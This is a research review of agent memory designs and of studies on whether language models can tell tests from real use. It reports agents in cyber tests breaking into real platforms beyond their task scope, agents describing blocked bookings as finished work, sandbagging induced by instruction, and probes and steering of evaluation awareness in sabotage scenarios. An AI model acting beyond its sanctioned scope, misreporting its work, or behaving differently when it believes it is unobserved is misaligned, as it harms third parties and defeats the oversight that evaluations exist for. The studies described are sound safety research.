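An agent that keeps its plans only in the conversation has to find them again at every step. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, keep them in a separate store instead. Each intention has three parts:

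I = (φ, α, σ)

φ is the trigger, α is the action, and σ is the status, which can be pending, done or cancelled. The agent goes through four operations at each step:

1. *Form.* Turn any new commitment in the text into an entry with the status "pending".
2. *Revise.* Change the trigger if somebody reschedules the task, the action if somebody replaces it, or the status if somebody cancels it.
3. *Filter.* Keep only the pending entries that could be due now.
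4. *Decide.* Check any hidden channels that matter, select the tasks that are due and mark them as done.

The language model interprets the text, while ordinary code updates the entries. The table compares each model with and without the store on PM-Bench.

| Model | F1 without | F1 with | Updated tasks missed without | Updated tasks missed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 82.9% | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
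| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 70.1% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 57.2% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 66.2% | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The store improved every model's overall score, but two of the three small models still missed most updates. The store can keep a revised plan only if the model recognises the revision in the text.

The gain over the same model without the store is better evidence than Zhao and Wu's comparison of their best score with the earlier record of 65.1%. That figure is an average over eight models, and GPT-5.4 alone had reached 79.1%. Six memory systems that retrieve old notes by similarity lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score, to between 46.5% and 58.3%. This makes sense because a note about an old plan can closely match the current situation even if the plan no longer stands. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) also separates pending intentions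 from retrieved history, and requires each intention to cite the observations that support it.

Zhao and Wu's store marks an action as done when the agent selects it. This is fine in PM-Bench, where selecting a task is the same as performing it. With a real booking system, the store would record an attempt as a completed action.

### Letting only a receipt mark a step as done

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, use a stricter rule. Their record works out the status of each step in a project as follows:

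- CANCELLED if the user has cancelled the step.
- DONE if there is a valid receipt for it.
- BLOCKED if it depends on another step that isn't finished.
- TODO in all other cases.

A valid receipt contains a code for the step and a number that is new for each request. The agent can't mark a step as done by claiming to have finished it or by repeating an old receipt.

In each test project, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps without wanting them done again. The researchers varied how the agent received the record. The table shows the share of ten-step projects that the agent completed without error.

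| What the agent gets | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction based on the record | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a block on actions that conflict with the record | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The accurate checklist helped less than one might expect. In one project, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The checklist showed this step as DONE, and Qwen3-235B acknowledged that but repeated the step. An unverified checklist that the agent wrote itself worked better than the accurate one, at 70%.

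The high scores in the last row come partly from the design, since a program that attempted every request would score 99% with the same block in place. The row therefore mostly measures whether the record is correct. When the researchers introduced an average of slightly less than one error per project into the record, success fell from 98% to 72%.

Blocking an action can also lead an agent to report a success that didn't happen. When a booking by Qwen3.6-35B was blocked, the agent's reply still read like a report of finished work in 70 of 86 cases. Telling the agent about the block in the same turn eliminated these false reports.

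On PM-Bench, blocking did more harm than good. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when it could see the record and 70–72% when the system also gave it instructions or blocked its actions. With Qwen3.6-35B, the strictest block refused about 22 selections per run, of which 17 were correct. The model's score fell to 55%, below the 63% it reached from the conversation alone. Deciding whether a scene contains the right cue takes judgement, unlike checking whether a step already has a receipt, and the block enforces wrong judgements too.

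Stronger models may need less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning before each reply, completed all 32 of its projects from the conversation alone when the user stated in the instructions that each step happens only once, and 16 when the user did not.

Neither of these records has a status for an action that the agent performed and then undid. If the agent books a crew and later withdraws the booking, either "done" or "cancelled" would leave out part of what happened.

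### Notes that outlive their source

Agents that work over weeks store short notes and read them later, often without the conversation or document the notes came from. A note becomes stale through *supersession* when a later record changes or withdraws the record the note was based on, but nobody updates the note.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a constraint in their notes has been withdrawn. An agent inherits six one-line notes about a business. According to one, a targeted discount lost customers and the company must not use it again. A newer record withdraws this ban, but the note is unchanged. The agent may look up the sources of two notes before responding to a competitor's price cut. If it looks up the source of the discount note, it sees both the old and new records.

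In the main run, six models followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 cases. All 32 agents that saw the newer record acted on it, while only 2 of the other 118 acted the same way, so the problem was what the agents chose to check rather than how well they understood the record. They apparently treated a firm prohibition as settled, since they looked up the note's source about 20% of the time when the note stated the ban and 67% of the time when Nakayashiki removed the ban from it.

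When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups for the critical note, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This method requires knowing in advance which note matters. A general instruction to check notes that limit the action being considered worked equally well in a similar test with three such notes. Showing the date of each note's latest source made no clear difference.

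The test rightly counts obeying a withdrawn ban as an error. In practice, though, obeying a withdrawn ban may be safer than ignoring one in force, so an agent that can't check whether a ban still applies has some reason to follow the note.

### Summaries that drop when a fact held

A note can also lose information as soon as an agent writes it. If a user says "I am working at Corvida", the note may read "The user works at Corvida". The original wording suggests the job might be temporary, but the note doesn't.

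Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave three models pairs of statements that differed only in verb form, such as "is working" and "works". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works", or made an equivalent change, and left the "works" version as it was. The reverse never happened. Three released memory systems had the same tendency. With one choice of model, mem0 changed 49 of 128 such statements, Graphiti 47 of 95 and Letta 62 of 90. In separate tests, mem0 also dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes.

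The effect on later decisions is less consistent. GLM-5.2 acted on a note dated eight months earlier without asking the user in 64% of cases when the note used "works" and in 40% when it used "is working". The difference was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, reversed for one model, and absent for others. Asking the writer to preserve tense solved the problem for some models and made it worse for others.

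Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own words. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe a memory system that does so. It stores exact quotations separately from the claims drawn from them, and treats a claim as fact only if it is linked to a supporting quotation. It averaged 48.3 out of 100 on a test of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. On questions about contradictions it scored only 32.3, though this was also the best result.

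### Stores with two times

If an agent overwrites "closure planned" with "closure cancelled", it can no longer answer questions about the original plan. Some memory stores avoid this by keeping old entries and giving each one two time intervals. *Valid time* is when the fact was true in the world, and *transaction time* is when the store recorded it as current. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes a store of this kind built for chatbots.

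Suppose that the council adopts its plan to close the bridge on 10 March, and the agent records it on 12 March. The council cancels the plan on 20 April, but the agent hears of this only on 24 April. A complete record then has three entries:

| Entry | Content | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The council plans a closure on 1 May. | 10 March | open | 12 March | 24 April |
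| B | The council plans a closure on 1 May. | 10 March | 20 April | 24 April | open |
| C | The council plans no closure. | 20 April | open | 24 April | open |

Entry B corrects entry A by adding the date the plan ended. A query specifies a point in each kind of time, and an entry matches if each point falls within the entry's interval for that kind of time. Each interval includes its first day but not its last.

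| Question | Valid time | Transaction time | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the plan now, on 25 April? | 25 April | 25 April | C: no closure |
| What was the council planning on 1 April? | 1 April | 25 April | B: a closure |
| Why did the agent warn the bus company on 22 April? | 22 April | 22 April | A: it still had the closure on record |
| Was that warning correct? | 22 April | 25 April | C: no, the council had cancelled |

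The last two questions concern the same day, so answering both requires a store that records more than one kind of time. The closure date, 1 May, is in neither interval because it is part of the council's plan. None of the entries shows whether the bridge stayed open.

Two other designs help distinguish a change from a contradiction. In *TOKI* (2026), two entries contradict each other if they give different values for the same thing and their valid times overlap. A and C therefore contradict each other, while B and C describe a change. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) links each new fact to the one it supersedes, so a search that finds the cancellation can also find the plan.

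This works only if the store closes the right interval. As Niksarli and Baheti describe their store, an update ends the old entry's transaction time but leaves its valid time open, and creates no entry like B. Their agent's tool for searching the past filters only by valid time, so both the old plan and the cancellation would match a search for 25 April.

Their tests did not cover this problem. On questions about facts that had changed, searching by date found the answer 80% of the time, the same as an ordinary search of current entries. On questions about dates, it found 3 of 8 answers, while the ordinary search found 5. Niksarli and Baheti attribute this gap to the store picking 100 similar entries before filtering them by date, but with only eight questions, it could also be due to chance.

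### Correcting the history while the error remains

Systems that shorten or repair an agent's history may remove the record of its mistakes. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the mistake is still present in the environment. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 runs of the grid test from the point where an agent had entered a wrong value, using different versions of the history. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, were right at the end.

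| What the history contains | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| The original mistake | 50% |
| The mistake and an uninformative note | 51% |
| The mistake and a note that identifies it and gives the right value | 66% |
| A rewritten step in which the agent entered the right value | 44% |

The last two versions both contain the right value, but one helped and the other hurt. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that agents may use the history to work out what remains to be done. If an agent booked the crew for 2 May by mistake and somebody changed the date in its history to 1 May, the agent would have no reason to contact the crew, which would still arrive on the wrong day.

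This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss in the rewritten version came from entries other than the one in the rewritten step. The two versions also differ in ways besides accuracy. The helpful note was a message from the user and made clear that work remained, while the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action.

A second experiment, in AppWorld, also varied the environment. The researchers stopped an agent just after it changed a database. They either kept or removed the change, then showed the next agent a receipt that reported success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

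| Receipt | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The agents did better when the receipt was accurate, whether it reported success or failure. Six of the eight tested models showed this pattern clearly. The two receipts were not perfectly matched, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's normal response.

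A false report of failure can also cause problems, because the agent may repeat an action that worked. In the diversion signs example, the council would then pay for two crews. In tasks where the original step had added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again 51% of the time after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% of the time after a true success receipt.

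## Whether a model takes its own situation to be real

A receipt shows that a booking system recorded a booking for a road crew. If that system is a practice copy, the receipt is genuine but no crew will come. An agent can therefore have an accurate record of its actions and still be wrong about whether they affect anything outside the environment.

A model can judge its situation to be unreal in at least four ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

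| Judgement | Example | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fictional. | A user asks for a story in which an agent books a crew. | The booking is part of the story. | The user is fictional too. |
| It is hypothetical. | A user asks what the agent would do if the bridge had to close. | Nobody has requested a booking yet. | Nobody will act on the answer. |
| It is simulated. | The booking system is a copy that sends no crews. | A booking there brings nobody. | The agent's email is a copy as well. |
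| It is a test. | Somebody is measuring how the agent handles the request. | Somebody will probably examine the result. | The booking has no effect. |

The council could let the agent practise on a copy of the booking system without measuring anything, or it could measure how the agent handles a real booking. An agent that can't tell whether the system is a copy has good reason to treat it as real, because a careless action in the real system can close the wrong road, and unnecessary care with a copy does little harm.

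### Tests with real effects

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents joined in, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents in a routine cyber test taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm. AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose, whereas agents in earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had it by accident, according to Scientific American's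 *AI agents went rogue again*. In all these cases, an agent would have been right to conclude that it was in a test, but wrong to infer that nothing there was real.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) note in *Trilemma* that AISI's agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Mistaking the internet for a simulation may not fully explain their behavior, because DHInsights reports that one agent concluded at one point that it was probably on the real internet and continued anyway. AISI saw only a summary of that agent's reasoning, which may not closely match what the agent wrote.

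### Real, hypothetical and graded requests

Studies often combine some of the four judgements. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), where models play a dishonest seller, a model counts as "test-aware" if it suspects that it is in a test or simulation, or that the buyer is fictional. Mentioning the role does not count, since the prompt assigns it. The grading instructions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) define "hypothetical recognition" mainly as recognising that the user's purpose is testing. A high score therefore would not show that a model took the request to be hypothetical in the ordinary sense.

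Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to hypothetical requests than to tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. The hypothetical version lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, though it mostly increased ambiguous answers rather than compliance. Signs in the model's reasoning that it considered the task hypothetical rose from 12.0% to 23.3%, while signs that it suspected a test rose only from 1.7% to 3.9%. The model may simply have repeated the prompt's wording when it called a task hypothetical, but it seldom inferred that the task was a test.

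The researchers also sent 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response. Both introductions made the models more cautious, although they should have had opposite effects if models placed every situation on a single scale from "real" to "test". Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some mid-sized models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B.

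### Probes for tests and deployment

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from *deployment*, which means ordinary use. Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked at the activations of Llama 3.3 70B instead. One of their datasets asks the model whether it is undergoing an evaluation, with the answer "yes" in one copy of each question and "no" in the other. From these answers they computed a difference vector *v*, "yes" minus "no". To score a new prompt of *T* tokens, they averaged the scores of the tokens' activations *a* along it:

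score = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ · v

On a separate set of prompts labelled as test or deployment, this vector reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. A vector built from that set's own questions did slightly better, with 0.829 at layer 24. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The researchers chose the best layers using the same prompts, so the top scores may be slightly too high.

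The probe built from yes-or-no answers classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four existing sets of deception tests as test-like. That label is correct, since researchers wrote the prompts as tests, but some were also role-plays or scripted conversations, so the result doesn't show which of these features the probe detected.

Nayan and colleagues used the same method on 35 models. The highest AUROC was 0.860, in Llama 3.2 1B. The best layer was, at the median, 46% of the way through the model. In nearly every model, the probe did better than the model's own answers, but this comparison is imperfect because the probe scores and the answers came from different datasets.

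Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested probes and the models' own answers on the same dataset and also found that probes generally did better. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's AUROC was 0.873, but only 51% of the model's usable answers were right. However, AUROC needs no cut-off, whereas the model has to choose an answer, so a model that leans towards one answer can look worse than its probe.

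### Does steering change the judgement?

The first steering experiments had weak effects. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested the model was deployed recovered 83%. Nayan and colleagues steered three models at a single layer and changed the AUROC of the models' answers by at most 0.017.

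Steering at several layers had a larger effect. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layers 4, 9 and 15, the AUROC of its answers fell by up to 0.123. Steering towards "evaluation" also raised the success rate of harmful requests, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it, with changes of 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had none of these effects, so the direction influences behaviour.

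It is less clear that the direction represents "somebody is testing me". Mentioning a grader made models comply less on average, but steering towards "evaluation" made Llama 3.1 8B comply more. Calling the situation hypothetical also made some other models comply more. The direction may therefore represent a request seeming artificial more than somebody assessing the answer. Alternatively, Llama may respond to graders differently from the average of the 35 models.

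The effect of steering a single layer also depends on what researchers measure and how strongly they steer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a vector from prompts that introduced either a real user or an AI evaluator. Adding this vector to one layer, scaled to at most the average length of that layer's activations, made four models more likely to say that they were being tested. At the best settings, their average scores for such statements rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Some of the strongest settings produced empty or degraded text.

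Without steering, the probe's score for a prompt had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models that Heidari and colleagues probed. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, which left little variation for a probe to predict.

### A judgement about reality or the style of benchmarks

As with truth directions, a probe may detect something that usually accompanies the property researchers want to measure. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, tend to use formal wording and multiple-choice options, while real users often write casually. A fair test has to separate style from purpose, as in these examples:

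| | Benchmark style | Casual style |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A researcher asks, "Which road should buses use? (A) Dock Road (B) Mill Lane" | A researcher asks, "hi, which way do the buses go if the bridge is shut?" |
| Deployment | A teacher pastes in the same multiple-choice question for a lesson. | A passenger sends the same message. |

The text in each column is identical, so without other context a probe can detect only what the text suggests about its origin.

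Nayan and colleagues tried 5,733 prompts that combined style and purpose in this way. The best AUROC for the models' answers was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. It labelled nearly all the benchmark-style prompts as tests, whether they were tests or deployment prompts.

The researchers argue that the models' activations are more reliable than their answers, because a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts. But a reworded test question can still differ from a real user's request in other ways. The researchers also describe a 2026 study by Viliana Devbunova, in which probes trained on benchmarks and ordinary chats mostly tracked format, while probes trained on prompts that separated format from purpose picked up a real signal about purpose.

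Manek's results add to the doubt. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was near the end of most smaller models and earlier in the largest ones. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context more abstractly, making it available in earlier layers. In Qwen2.5 14B, however, the best layer was the first of 48 (depth 0.021), and Manek read the activations before that layer's attention, when each vector contains information only about its own token. The average over a prompt can reflect which words it contains but not how they fit together, so this probe is very unlikely to be detecting a judgement about the situation.

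Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In the largest models, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or inferring that somebody was testing a particular ability. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, but a second method gave similar results. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

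Difference vectors also transfer poorly between sources of prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used four of them to predict when a model built for studying evaluation awareness would output a predetermined marker. Across four sets of prompts, their median AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One vector scored 0.931 on one benchmark but did worse than chance on real users' chats.

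These probes therefore detect features that often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and much of what they detect seems to be style. The evidence doesn't show that they detect a judgement about whether actions have real effects. Researchers could test for this by independently varying whether the model is told that its tools are real or copies, and whether it is told that anybody is grading it, while keeping the rest of the wording the same.

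### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A long agent task gives a model more evidence about whether its situation is real than a single prompt does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate cues in the *task*, such as an unusual opportunity to sabotage safety research, from cues in the *environment*, such as a tool whose replies look invented. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a language model summarise the tasks. They then reran those tasks in a simulation where another model played the user and produced the tools' replies. They used the same simulation for scenarios in which the agent could sabotage research.

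| Records | Task | Environment | Do models identify them as tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Ordinary | Real | This is the baseline. |
| Repeated tasks | Ordinary | Simulated | About as often as staff use |
| Sabotage scenarios | Unusual | Simulated | Much more often |

Models from 2025 had to choose which of two records came from a test. On ordinary tasks run in a simulation, most did worse than guessing and the best was right 62% of the time, so they had little ability to tell the simulation from real use. Sabotage scenarios in the same simulation still looked like tests, so the task itself must have made them recognizable.

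Counting how often a model says it may be in a test can miss its ability to tell tests from real use. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 13% to 17% of the research scenarios, compared with 27% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use.

Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily make a test unrepresentative, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion in deployment. That is reasonable if such tasks occur in deployment, but it also means a model could take a real opportunity for sabotage to be a test. A more realistic simulation would not prevent this mistake, because the task itself causes the suspicion.
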